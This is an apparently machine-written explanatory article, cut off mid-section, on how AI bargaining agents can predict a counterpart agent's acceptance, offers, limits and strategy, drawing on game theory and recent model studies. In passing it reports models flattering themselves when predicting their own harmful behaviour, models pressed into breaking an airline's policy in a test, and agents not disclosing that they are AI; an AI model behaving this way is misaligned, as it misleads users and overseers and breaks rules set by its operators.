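# Predicting how other AI agents will act in bargaining and negotiation

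## What predicting an AI counterpart involves

People and companies have begun to let AI agents buy and sell for them. These agents are programs that use a language model to send messages, make offers and close deals without a person approving each step. When both sides use one, the two agents bargain with each other. Predicting an AI counterpart means estimating what the other side's agent will do, or what drives its behaviour, from the little of that behaviour the predictor can see. The predictor can be a language model, a statistical program or a person.

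A buyer's agent told to pay at most $800 for a refurbished laptop might meet a seller's agent that asks $900. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) starts from the same situation, "a buyer bot facing an unknown seller". The buyer's side cannot see which language model the seller's agent runs on, what its prompts contain, or what control code and fixed rules surround the model. It also does not know the lowest price the laptop's owner would accept, say $650, and the seller's side does not know the buyer's $800 limit.

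The buyer's agent could try to predict five different things.

| Target | Question in the laptop case | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Will the seller's agent take $700 now? | Probably not; a 20% chance |
| Next offer | If it refuses, what price will it name? | About $850 |
| Values | What matters to the seller besides price? | Collection this week |
| Walk-away point | Below what price is no deal better? | $650 |
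| Strategy | By what rule does it move between offers? | Stays near $900, then drops late |

Shapira and colleagues call forecasts of acceptance "response prediction" and forecasts of the next offer "proposal prediction." Anyone can check either forecast once the move appears in the transcript, which happens soon after. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a staff marketplace run by agents, a seller's agent asked $75 for a folding bike, received an offer of $55 and countered with $65. A correct proposal prediction would have been $65, made before the counteroffer.

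The transcript never directly shows values, walk-away points or strategies, but they are still worth estimating. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) explains that it is often better to work out the causes of behaviour, such as preferences, private information and beliefs, than to learn a strategy by observation. A strategy covers every situation that might arise, which is far too much to observe, and the other party may have an incentive to misrepresent it. For example, when someone first offers a seller $640, a predictor based only on counts of past replies has little relevant evidence, while one that estimates the seller's limit at $650 would predict a refusal.

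The things to predict about an opponent overlap. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) groups the field's work under three questions, namely what the opponent wants, what it will do and when, and what type of player it is. They note that the opponent's walk-away price is enough to tell which offers are acceptable when price is the only issue, but not when the deal also covers delivery dates or warranties. They also include the deadline among the things to learn, and one can think of it as a walk-away point in time.

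Still, an agent can do well on one target and badly on another. In *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026), language models sold to simulated buyers whose willingness to pay was hidden. The models closed more than 99% of their deals, yet the best of them earned only slightly more than a seller that priced at random, and far less than one that followed a simple rule for lowering its price step by step. A seller can close deals easily by asking too little. The result doesn't show whether the models estimated the buyers poorly or used good estimates poorly, and both faults are common enough to need separate tests.

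### The parts of an AI agent

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, give a short formula: an agent is a language model plus a harness, the code that wraps around the model and controls how it runs. "Scaffold" is another word for the harness together with its prompts and fixed rules. For prediction it helps to look at four parts separately.

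The language model turns text into text. The instructions specify whom the agent acts for, what to obtain and how to behave. The scaffold repeatedly builds a prompt from the instructions and the negotiation so far, sends it to the model, extracts a price from the reply and passes the offer on. It may also overrule the model, for example with a line of code that refuses any price below $650, however friendly the model's message was. Memory is the record of earlier rounds or deals. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to store this record and put the relevant part back into the prompt.

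Two agents can therefore use the same language model and bargain quite differently. Shapira and colleagues took their test agents from a university hackathon where all 34 teams had to use the same small family of Google models. The teams' agents differed in their prompts, control logic and fallback rules.

A negotiator can see very little of an AI counterpart's reasoning. In the supply-chain bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the supplier's agent produces a public and a private block of output at every turn. The buyer receives only the public block, which contains the action, the terms and a short message. The private block contains the agent's reasoning and its current belief about whether the buyer has high or low demand.

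Commercial standards make a similar distinction. Google's specification for Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different makers work together, includes a principle of "opaque execution", under which agents cooperate using declared capabilities and exchanged information and need not share their internal thoughts, plans or tools. Each agent publishes a card describing itself. The documentation for Google Cloud's *AgentCard* lists fields for a name, a description, the supported interfaces, a version and a set of skills, but not for a price limit or the underlying model.

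A predictor can sometimes guess the counterpart's model anyway, because the list of likely candidates is short. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all of them relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. But most of the 30 did not disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they were AI, so a buyer's agent may first have to work out whether its counterpart is a program or a person.

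### Terms from games and bargaining

A payoff is a number that says how good an outcome is for one party. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, gives the buyer this one, where *p* is the agreed price:

*u*(*p*) = reservation price − *p* if the parties agree, and 0 if they do not.

If the laptop buyer's limit is $800, a deal at $700 gives them a payoff of 100, while a deal at $820 gives them −20, which is worse than no deal.

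The reservation value is the worst deal a party would still accept rather than walk away. In talks about price alone, it is called the reservation price, which here is $800 for the buyer and $650 for the seller. It depends on what each party can get elsewhere. For example, the prompts in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tell each agent that it can always trade with the market at its reservation price if the bargaining fails. In one condition, both agents know each other's reservation price. In others, one or both know only that the other's reservation price lies within a stated interval, with every value equally likely.

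The range of possible agreement runs from the seller's limit to the buyer's, here from $650 to $800. Any price within it leaves both better off than no deal, and they are bargaining over how to divide the $150 between the limits. If the seller's limit were $850, no price would be acceptable to both, and the correct prediction would be that the talks fail.

A best response is the action with the highest expected value, given a prediction of what the other party will do. Suppose the buyer's agent values the item at $800 and can make one last offer, and the predictor gives $660 a 30% chance of acceptance and $700 a 90% chance. The lower offer is worth 0.3 × $140 = $42 on average and the higher one 0.9 × $100 = $90, so $700 is the best response. The lower offer would be better if its chance of acceptance were above about 64%. An inaccurate prediction therefore does no harm as long as the error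 doesn't move it across that threshold.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 1. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. The best response to a driver who goes straight is to swerve, and the best response to one who swerves is to go straight. There are therefore two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and the payoffs don't determine which will occur. Bargaining can have many more equilibria, so knowing the payoffs narrows the prediction but doesn't determine the price. If the seller's agent will accept nothing below $725 and the buyer's agent will pay nothing above $725, neither can gain by changing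 alone, and the same holds for every other price between $650 and $800.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, aims and intentions to others and use these to predict their behavior. Suppose a seller's agent wrongly believes that the buyer needs a laptop by Friday. A predictor with theory of mind expects the agent to hold its price until Friday because of that belief, even though it is false. Words like "believes" and "wants" are shorthand when applied to a program. A buyer's agent "wants" a low price in the sense that it regularly picks low prices over high ones, and a predictor can use that pattern without deciding whether the agent has an inner life.

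### Where the problem comes from

Game theorists were the first to formally study how to predict an opponent's moves. In "fictitious play", which George Brown described in 1951, each player counts how often the other has made each move and treats those frequencies as the other's strategy. If a counterpart has refused seven out of ten low offers, the player expects it to refuse the next one with 70% probability. In Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's "rational learning" (1993), the player instead assigns a probability to each of a set of candidate strategies and revises those probabilities after every move. Much of game theory, though, assumes perfectly rational players, which real programs are not. As Baarslag and colleagues point out, that assumption lets theorists derive the strategies by analysis, without learning about a particular opponent.

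Research on automated negotiation grew from the early 1980s, and its first opponent models appeared around 1997. The typical setting was the alternating-offers protocol, in which two programs take turns proposing deals until one accepts or time runs out. These programs could exchange thousands of bids in under a minute, while people may exchange as few as ten. Language-model agents are closer to people in this respect. In the games that Shapira and colleagues used, talks averaged about three to six rounds. A method that learns from a long series of bids therefore has little data, but it can also use free text, which the older programs did not offer.

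The third source is research on agents that model other agents, in settings from chess and poker to robot soccer. Chess programs traditionally planned against a perfect opponent. Researchers then saw that real players have weaknesses, and that a program that uses them can do better than one that always assumes perfect play. The term "opponent modelling" dates from that period. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) brought this research together. It defines a model as a function that takes part of the interaction history and predicts the modelled agent's next action, goal, beliefs or type. In bargaining, a counterpart model describes what the counterpart wants, believes and tends to do.

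Their survey also sorts methods by whether they assume that the other agent always does the same thing in the same situation or sometimes chooses at random, and whether they assume that its behaviour is fixed or that it learns. Early methods mostly assumed fixed behaviour, since changing behaviour is harder to track. Consistent and fixed behaviour are both less safe to assume with a language-model agent, because it may respond to the same situation with different wording and a different price, and because everything the buyer says becomes part of its next prompt.

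### Cooperation and exploitation

Dafoe and colleagues name four abilities that cooperation draws on: understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. They illustrate the role of understanding with a game in which two researchers each choose a problem to work on. One strictly prefers problem C and would like the other to join. The other is happy with C or D, as long as they work together. If the flexible researcher doesn't know the colleague's preference, they may choose different problems, which leaves both worse off. If the flexible researcher does know it, they can predict that the colleague will choose C and choose it too. The correct prediction is enough to make both better off, and neither has to give anything up.

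Part of this argument still applies in bargaining, where the two sides' interests conflict. A buyer's agent that wrongly estimates the seller's lowest acceptable price at $820 will walk away from a deal worth $150 to the two sides together. If the agent works out that the seller needs to sell the laptop this week, it can offer to collect it tomorrow in return for a lower price, which may suit both.

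The same knowledge can be used equally well to exploit a counterpart. A buyer's agent that correctly estimates the seller's minimum at $650 knows that a deal is possible, but also that an offer of $655, if accepted, would leave the buyer with $145 of the $150 surplus. Baarslag and colleagues describe a similar use of deadlines, in which an agent that knows its opponent must finish first can stall and wait for concessions. Dafoe and colleagues make the general point about coercion and deception. Knowing a party's weaknesses helps anyone who wants to threaten it, and an agent that learns to send messages others take as honest also learns a skill needed for lying.

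Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, measured how much a seller might learn in this way. They gave a buyer's agent a description of a shopper, such as a consultant who flies often, with no budget figure, and let it discuss headphones with a seller's agent for up to four turns. A separate language model then read the transcript and estimated the most the shopper would pay. Across six intended spending limits from $50 to $500, the estimate rose by about a dollar for each extra dollar in the limit, and the average error was $48. After the researchers removed every mention of the shopper's job, lifestyle and possessions from the transcripts, the estimate still rose by 93 cents per dollar, because the way the agent shopped revealed the limit. When the agent instead received just a budget figure and an instruction to keep it secret, the estimate rose by only 21 cents per dollar.

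The near-perfect figure needs some caution. The researchers wrote each profile to suggest a particular price level, so the experiment measures how well one model recovers that intended level, and real shoppers don't fit price levels as neatly. Even so, the comparison between the two kinds of instruction is hard to dismiss. It suggests a tradeoff, because an agent that knows more about the person it represents can also reveal more through its behaviour.

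People disagree about whether better prediction is good overall. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to leave people better off. They argue that gains from cooperation add up, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when both sides have them, much as two chess players who both train stay evenly matched. This argument depends heavily on the gains being widely shared. A retailer's agent that has talked with many thousands of shoppers is not evenly matched with an agent buying headphones for one person, so there is little reason to expect gains in coercive skill to cancel out between them.

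### The order of work

Before any offer is made, the buyer's agent needs an expectation of how this kind of seller's agent behaves, based on what it knows about language models, the market and perhaps people. Each offer and message then gives it reason to revise that expectation. For example, a drop from $900 to $890 suggests a less flexible seller than a drop to $800.

The revised estimate can turn out wrong for two reasons. First, an agent that has conceded slowly for eight rounds may behave differently under pressure, such as in the last round or after a threat. Second, the seller's agent may be building its own model of the buyer. Baarslag and colleagues report that agents that never adapt become exploitable once an opponent has seen enough of their behaviour. A capable counterpart therefore has good reason to change its behaviour, which can make an estimate based on its earlier offers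 out of date.

The buyer's agent chooses an offer only after making the prediction, and the choice should reflect both the prediction and how certain it is. The last step is to test the predictor by comparing its predictions with decisions it had no data on, preferably made by agents that were also new to it. A deal at $700 does not prove that the predictor was right about the seller, who might have accepted $660.

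## What to expect before the first move

Before the seller's agent sends a message or names a price, the buyer's agent can use three sources to predict what it will do. Bargaining theory predicts what a rational seller would do. Earlier tests show how particular language models have behaved in similar situations. The buyer's side can also ask a language model how the seller's agent is likely to act. These predictions often differ, and how much to rely on each depends mainly on whether the buyer's side knows which model runs the seller's agent.

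### Bargaining theory

In the laptop case, the two sides' limits alone don't determine the price. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a form of bargaining that has only one solution. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a surplus, for as many rounds as they like, and each knows everything relevant about the other. Each party values its share less the later it arrives, and its discount factor measures how much of the value remains after a one-round delay. At 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now. Rubinstein also ruled out empty threats, so a party refuses an offer only if refusing leaves it better off.

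Call the discount factor of the party that proposes first *d1* and the other party's *d2*. Let *x* be the share the first proposer keeps, and *y* the share the other party would keep if it were the one proposing. The other party can refuse and get *y* one round later, which is worth *d2* × *y* now. The first proposer therefore offers exactly that much and keeps *x* = 1 − *d2* × *y*. The same reasoning from the other side gives *y* = 1 − *d1* × *x*. Solving the two equations gives the proposer's share:

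*x* = (1 − *d2*) / (1 − *d1* × *d2*)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer's share is 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53%. A laptop buyer who proposes first would keep about $79 of the $150 surplus and pay $721. If the seller proposed first, the price would be $729. Either way, the other side accepts at once because it has nothing to gain by waiting. Patience matters far more than who goes first. If the seller's discount factor were 0.4 and the buyer's still 0.9, a buyer who proposed first would keep 94% of the surplus and pay $659.

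*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the supply-chain study, compared language models with an extension of this theory in which the buyer has private information about demand. Both agents received both discount factors. Greater patience increased an agent's share of the surplus, but by less than the theory predicted. With a discount factor of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, the theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13% of the surplus, but buyers got 40%. With the discount factors reversed, it predicted 91%, and buyers got 71%. Proposing first made almost no difference. Talks lasted 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a predicted 1.25.

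One correction is to move the theoretical prediction towards an even split, but the right amount varies. These agents' deals departed from an even split by about half as much as predicted when the theory favoured the buyer, and by about a quarter as much when it favoured the seller. When top models from different companies bargained with each other, the figures were about three quarters for the buyer and a tenth for the seller. Individual deals also varied widely, and patience, proposing order, the buyer's level of demand and the model's capability tier together explained only about 15% of the variation in buyers' shares. The theory can therefore predict fairly well whether a change in patience will raise or lower the average price, but it predicts individual prices poorly.

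The tendency towards an even split probably has something to do with fairness. In the ultimatum game, one party proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, yet people often refuse low offers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that several studies have found language models refuse them too, unless they are instructed to act as purely rational maximisers. A buyer's agent can't see whether the seller's agent has such an instruction.

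It can't see the seller's discount factor either, so it doesn't know how patient the seller is. Patience helps in real markets. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices. A person's patience reflects real circumstances, such as needing the money by Friday. An AI agent's patience can come from its prompt, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* treats it as a setting that the agent's owner is free to choose. An owner in a hurry can therefore deploy an agent that bargains as if it had no deadline. Knowing that the laptop's owner is short of money is less useful for predicting how the agent will bargain than it would be if the owner were bargaining in person.

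Opening offers also depart from the theory. Rubinstein's buyer opens with a price that the seller will accept immediately. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), buyers and sellers could agree on any price from $225,000 to $235,000, and in one version they exchanged only numbers. Every language-model buyer opened at $225,000, a price that gave the seller no gain. People opened nearer the middle and settled at about $230,000. The models included GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, which are small and now old, so newer agents may open differently.

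Theory works better when one choice is best whatever the other side does. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a "harmony game", in which cooperating always earns more than not cooperating. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were trying to match what their partner had done. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time. For recent models, the theoretical answer is therefore a good first guess in a game this simple. Price bargaining has no choice that is always best, so it helps to know how the particular model tends to behave.

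### How model families have behaved

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the broadest set of measurements, covering more than 800,000 decisions by 25 models from seven developers in 38 standard games. Each prompt gave the rules, the history so far and the total number of rounds, and labelled the options with neutral letters such as J and F so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not influence the choice.

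The models scored similarly in some kinds of game. In coordination games, where both players gain by choosing the same option, scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, and the typical difference from the average was 6% of that average. It was 11% in games of strategic depth, such as guessing two thirds of the average guess. Competitiveness scores in auctions and similar games also varied little. In these games, a predictor is only slightly less accurate if it doesn't know which model it faces.

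Models' average cooperation rates across ten cooperation games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Four of the games were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In Affonso's standard version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores more by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. People cooperate in about 37% of prisoner's dilemmas that they play only once.

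The models at the two extremes faced different opponents, which could explain some of the gap between them. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, themselves and a set of simple fixed programs, with five trials of each pairing. The nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6, played only the fixed programs, once each. But the models also differed widely when compared more fairly, on their replies to the same move. After its opponent had cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%.

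How an agent responds to cooperation and to defection is more useful for prediction than its overall cooperation rate. Opus 4.6 mostly copied its opponent's last move, cooperating only 4.5% of the time after a defection. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6% of the time after cooperation and almost never after a defection. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%).

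A model that cooperates often may still bargain hard. In games where players claim shares of a fixed sum, the average claims of the models that Affonso matched against each other ranged from 32% to 51%, and were unrelated to how often the models cooperated. A model's bargaining record is therefore more relevant than its cooperation record for predicting how it will haggle over a laptop.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports how models from three companies split the surplus when they bargained with copies of themselves. Buyers got on average 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. A high buyer's share can come from a tough buyer or a soft seller, and matching the companies' top models against each other separated the two. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller, so much of its buyers' success in self-play came from its sellers being soft. Gemini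 3 Pro had looked even-handed in self-play but took 67% as a buyer against the other two.

### The last round

When two players know that their prisoner's dilemma will last ten rounds, each does better by defecting in round ten, because no later round remains in which to punish it. Since both will defect in round ten anyway, neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. This reasoning, called backward induction, predicts defection from the start. People don't behave this way, though their cooperation rate usually falls to between 10% and 20% by the last round.

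Affonso found three patterns among the models:

- Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated 56% to 59% of the time in round ten.
- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 30% to zero.
- GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

These patterns don't always hold across a company's models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 47% to under 2% in the last round, much like the Gemini models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 61% to 32%, which fits none of the three patterns.

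Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation in itself, but notes that they may just not apply backward induction. The figures also depend partly on their opponents. Opus 4.6's last-round cooperation rate of 57% is about what its overall responses to cooperation and defection would predict if six in ten of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. A predictor should expect a much higher rate against a partner that had cooperated throughout.

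de Melo and colleagues found just that. Their models played 20 rounds against scripted partners, some generous and some exploitative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with generous partners in the last round, and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. If the reputation was bad, its choice depended partly on whether the partner's face, shown as a picture, had displayed friendly or hostile emotions.

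This conflicts with Affonso's finding that Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round. Differences between the experiments could explain the conflict, since de Melo and colleagues used a cover story about choosing projects, gave the models information about their partner's reputation and asked them to explain each decision. Whatever the cause, a sharp pattern in one test didn't hold in a different setting, so a predictor shouldn't treat it as a fixed trait of the model. Price negotiations also differ from these experiments because a refusal at the deadline leaves both sides without a deal.

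Overall cooperation rates in this experiment were also much closer together than Affonso's range would suggest: 57% for Claude, 54% for GPT-5.2 and 52% for Gemini 3. The partner mattered most. The three models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones. If the seller uses a recent leading model, knowing how the buyer's own agent will behave may be more useful than knowing which model the seller uses, except at the end of the game.

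### What a new version changes

A predictor will often have records of an earlier version of the model it faces, but the newer version may cooperate much more or much less. Affonso reports that cooperation by OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation by Google's models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Part of OpenAI's fall reflects size, since the Nano model is smaller than the Mini. Comparing each version with its closest predecessor, tested against the same kinds of opponents, shows the effect of a new version more clearly.

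| Earlier version | Later version | Cooperation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | GPT-4.1 Mini | 50.3% to 38.5% | −11.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-5 Mini | 38.5% to 6.3% | −32.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.4 | 23.0% to 48.4% | +25.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.3% to 28.5% | +20.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 28.5% to 56.8% | +28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2% to 35.7% | −20.5 |
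| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.4% to 71.5% | +1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% to 70.9% | +1.9 |

Google's rise did not continue with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's fall did not continue with GPT-5.4, so extrapolating either trend would have given a wrong prediction, badly so for Gemini. Assuming that a new version will behave like the previous one also works poorly for these two companies, missing by 23 points on average across their six pairs. Predicting 39%, the average of all 25 models, would have missed by only about 12.5 points. This comparison slightly favors the overall average, which includes the models being predicted, but the difference is large. For the two Claude pairs, the previous version is a far better guide than the overall average.

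Across Affonso's data as a whole, the developer is the strongest predictor of cooperation, but the company's name alone narrows the forecast very little for OpenAI or Google. Cooperation ranges from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's.

A model's average cooperation and its last-round cooperation can also change separately. Claude Sonnet's overall cooperation barely changed between versions 4.5 and 4.6, but its last-round cooperation rose from 32% to 59%. Gemini Pro's average fell by 20 points, while its last-round rate stayed at zero. To predict a specific behaviour, a predictor should look at the record of that behaviour.

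Other tests of recent models add to the doubt about long-term trends. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, cooperation rose from 43% with GPT-4o to 54% with GPT-5.2, while the Claude models tested, 3.5 and 4.6, both cooperated 57% of the time. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. When GPT-5.4 Mini was prompted to revise its own first answer, up to 70% of runs ended in mostly cooperative populations. That result is hard to reconcile with a steady decline in cooperation among OpenAI's small models, although it measures the share of runs rather than a cooperation rate.

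Testing each new version is safest, and it doesn't have to cost much. Affonso's entire study cost $1,950 in model fees, and the trials of Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive model, cost less than $70.

### Asking a language model

A seller's agent has an obvious reason to mislead a buyer's agent that asks whether it would accept $700. If the buyer's side knows which model the seller's agent runs on, it can instead ask its own copy of that model, which has no stake in the answer. This would work well if language models could accurately predict their own behavior.

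In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether AI models can predict their own behaviour. They used nine evaluations, none involving bargaining, that covered behaviour such as lying under pressure, discrimination and breaking company rules. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models, running each frontier model with and without a reasoning mode, for twelve entries in total. Each evaluation had several conditions. For example, one evaluation measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when a user objected, and its conditions were academic subjects. The researchers then asked each model to predict its rate in each condition and calculated the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means the predictions don't help tell conditions apart.

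| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The same, with a record of its own past behaviour | 0.19 |
| The same, with the exact test items instead | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", with the exact items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

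When models had only a description to go on, their answers about themselves were almost useless for predicting their behaviour. Showing them the exact items helped, but their answers about themselves were still no better than their answers about AI agents in general, and predicted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own. The models seem to answer from a general idea of how AI assistants behave rather than from special knowledge of themselves. Frontier models showed no detectable advantage in self-knowledge over smaller ones, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small advantage.

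The one clear effect of asking models about "you" was to make their answers more flattering. When they predicted harmful behaviour from a description, their predictions were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A buyer's side that has to rely on asking should therefore ask what a capable AI agent would do, and show the model the actual offers and messages.

Measurement noise accounts for part of any shortfall in these correlations. In one evaluation, a model played an airline's customer service agent, and users pressed it to make changes that the airline's policy forbade. The researchers ran each task eight times. A model that breaks the policy a quarter of the time has a 10% chance of showing no violations in eight runs, which would make even a perfect predictor look wrong. The noise ceiling is the correlation that a perfect predictor would be expected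 to reach given this noise. Blandfort and Pawar estimated it by simulating repeated measurements from the observed rates and checking how well they agreed, leaving out cases where noise outweighed the signal. Self-prediction from the exact items typically reached 27% of the ceiling, and the average behaviour of other models typically reached 69%, so noise explains only part of why asking a model predicts its behaviour poorly.

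The noise ceiling also helps show where the average of other models will predict poorly. If *r* is the correlation between one model's behaviour and the others' average, and *c* is the noise ceiling, then 1 − (*r* / *c*)² estimates the share of reliable variation that is specific to that model. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, that share is about 56%. It was about 4% on a test of academic knowledge, because models tend to do badly on the same subjects. On the airline policy test it was about 97%, and the average of other models correlated with behaviour at −0.09.

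The average behaviour of other models helps predict a new model's behaviour only when models respond to the situation in similar ways. Suppose one model gives in to requests for refunds but never to requests to change a flight, and another does the opposite. Their average is the same for both requests, so it doesn't help predict which one a third model will grant.

The figure of −0.09 is uncertain because the final airline test had only seven conditions, and a single correlation based on seven points can easily be off by 0.4. The same kind of average had reached 0.32 on the conditions set aside for tuning. Asking did not solve the problem, since even the best of the fifteen methods on the final test, averaging other models' answers about themselves, reached only 0.24.

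Models seem to behave alike in some parts of bargaining but not in others. All nine models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* responded to patience in the same direction and less strongly than theory predicts, so their average response should be a fairly good guide to how a new model will respond. Last-round choices in the prisoner's dilemma vary much more between models, so an average of those could be badly misleading.

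Asking a model questions is a better way to predict its decisions when the questions are about the world. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields. One was the game Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf. For some questions, the models estimated how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf. For others, they made a decision, such as whether to vote that player out. A capable model's stated probabilities predicted its decisions well, ranking pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

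A buyer with a copy of the seller's model could use this by describing the talks so far and asking it how likely the buyer is to pay more than $750. A high estimate suggests that the seller's agent will hold out. Nobody has yet tested this in bargaining, and it depends on guessing the seller's prompt reasonably well, since the copy needs roughly the same information as the seller's agent.

### Choosing and weighting the sources

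If the model is known, the best starting point is a record of how that exact version played the most similar game available. If there is none, the buyer's side can run its own trials, which should be as close as possible to the real negotiation. When Blandfort and Pawar tried to predict behaviour by running models on invented scenarios that resembled the real tests, the correlation averaged only 0.14.

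After a few trials of a new model, a forecast should still give some weight to the average of other models. In Affonso's data, models' average cooperation rates typically differ from each other by about 20 points, while a single model's rate typically varies by about 35 points from one trial to the next. A standard way to combine the two is to give *n* trials of the model itself a weight of *n* / (*n* + 3), and the average of all models the rest. The 3 is roughly 35² divided by 20². Three trials then get the same weight as the average, and ten trials get 77% of the weight. If a new model cooperated 70% of the time over ten varied trials, the forecast would be about 63%, given the overall average of 39%. The 3 would be different for another behaviour, and smaller where models differ more.

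Theory is still useful when the model is known, mainly for adjusting a forecast based on past tests to new circumstances. If those tests used equally patient parties and the seller now seems to be in a hurry, the forecast should move in the buyer's favour, but by less than Rubinstein's formula implies.

**If the other agent's model is uncertain**, the forecast should average the likely candidates' records, weighted by the probability of each. In cross-play, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that GPT-5.2 kept 43% of the surplus as a seller, Gemini 3 Pro 48% and Qwen3-Max 27%. Applied to the laptop's $150 surplus, these shares give prices of about $715, $722 and $691. A buyer who puts the chances of facing each model at 50%, 30% and 20% would expect a price of about $712. These prices are rough because the shares come from supply contracts, and the study didn't include Claude.

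A separate forecast for each candidate model is useful alongside the average. If the seller's agent is equally likely to run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2, a 50% forecast of last-round cooperation with a generous partner is reasonable. But one of these models nearly always cooperates in that situation and the other nearly always defects, so any further evidence about which model the agent runs on would be valuable.

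The wording of messages might help identify the model behind an agent. Blandfort and Pawar cite work in which classifiers identified the model behind a text with high accuracy. Affonso, however, found that the reasoning that models wrote during games barely distinguished one developer's models from another's, except for Anthropic's. A seller's agent sends only short messages and may be following a prescribed style, so the buyer's side should be slow to rule out any model.

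**If the model is unknown**, the best starting point is the average measured behaviour of several recent models in a similar situation. Theory can indicate which way to adjust it. Asking a language model about AI agents in general is a fallback for situations that nobody has measured. Adding its answers to existing measurements is unlikely to help. On Blandfort and Pawar's tuning data, the average of other models alone gave a correlation of 0.61. Adding self-predictions with equal weight lowered it to 0.51, and using weights learned from the data brought it only to 0.56.

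For the laptop, this means expecting a price near the middle of the range, with a wide margin on both sides. Even a correct guess about the model shouldn't narrow that margin too much. Most of these tests used plain prompts, but the seller's agent may have instructions in another language, a fixed rule against selling below $700, or an owner who told it never to make the first concession.

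## How AI agents differ from people and their cultures

Cultural understanding is knowledge of the norms, expectations and meanings that a human group shares. In bargaining, it includes knowing which offers a seller will find insulting, how seriously to take a first price, and that "I couldn't possibly" often invites another offer. Knowing a group's norms makes its members easier to predict, because most of them follow those norms most of the time. A seller's AI agent writes in the same phrases but may not follow the same norms.

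Language models pick up cultural understanding from text. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, and a model can't continue a haggling scene well without some understanding of how haggling works. They then train it on people's judgements of its answers, which favours replies that those people find polite and fair.

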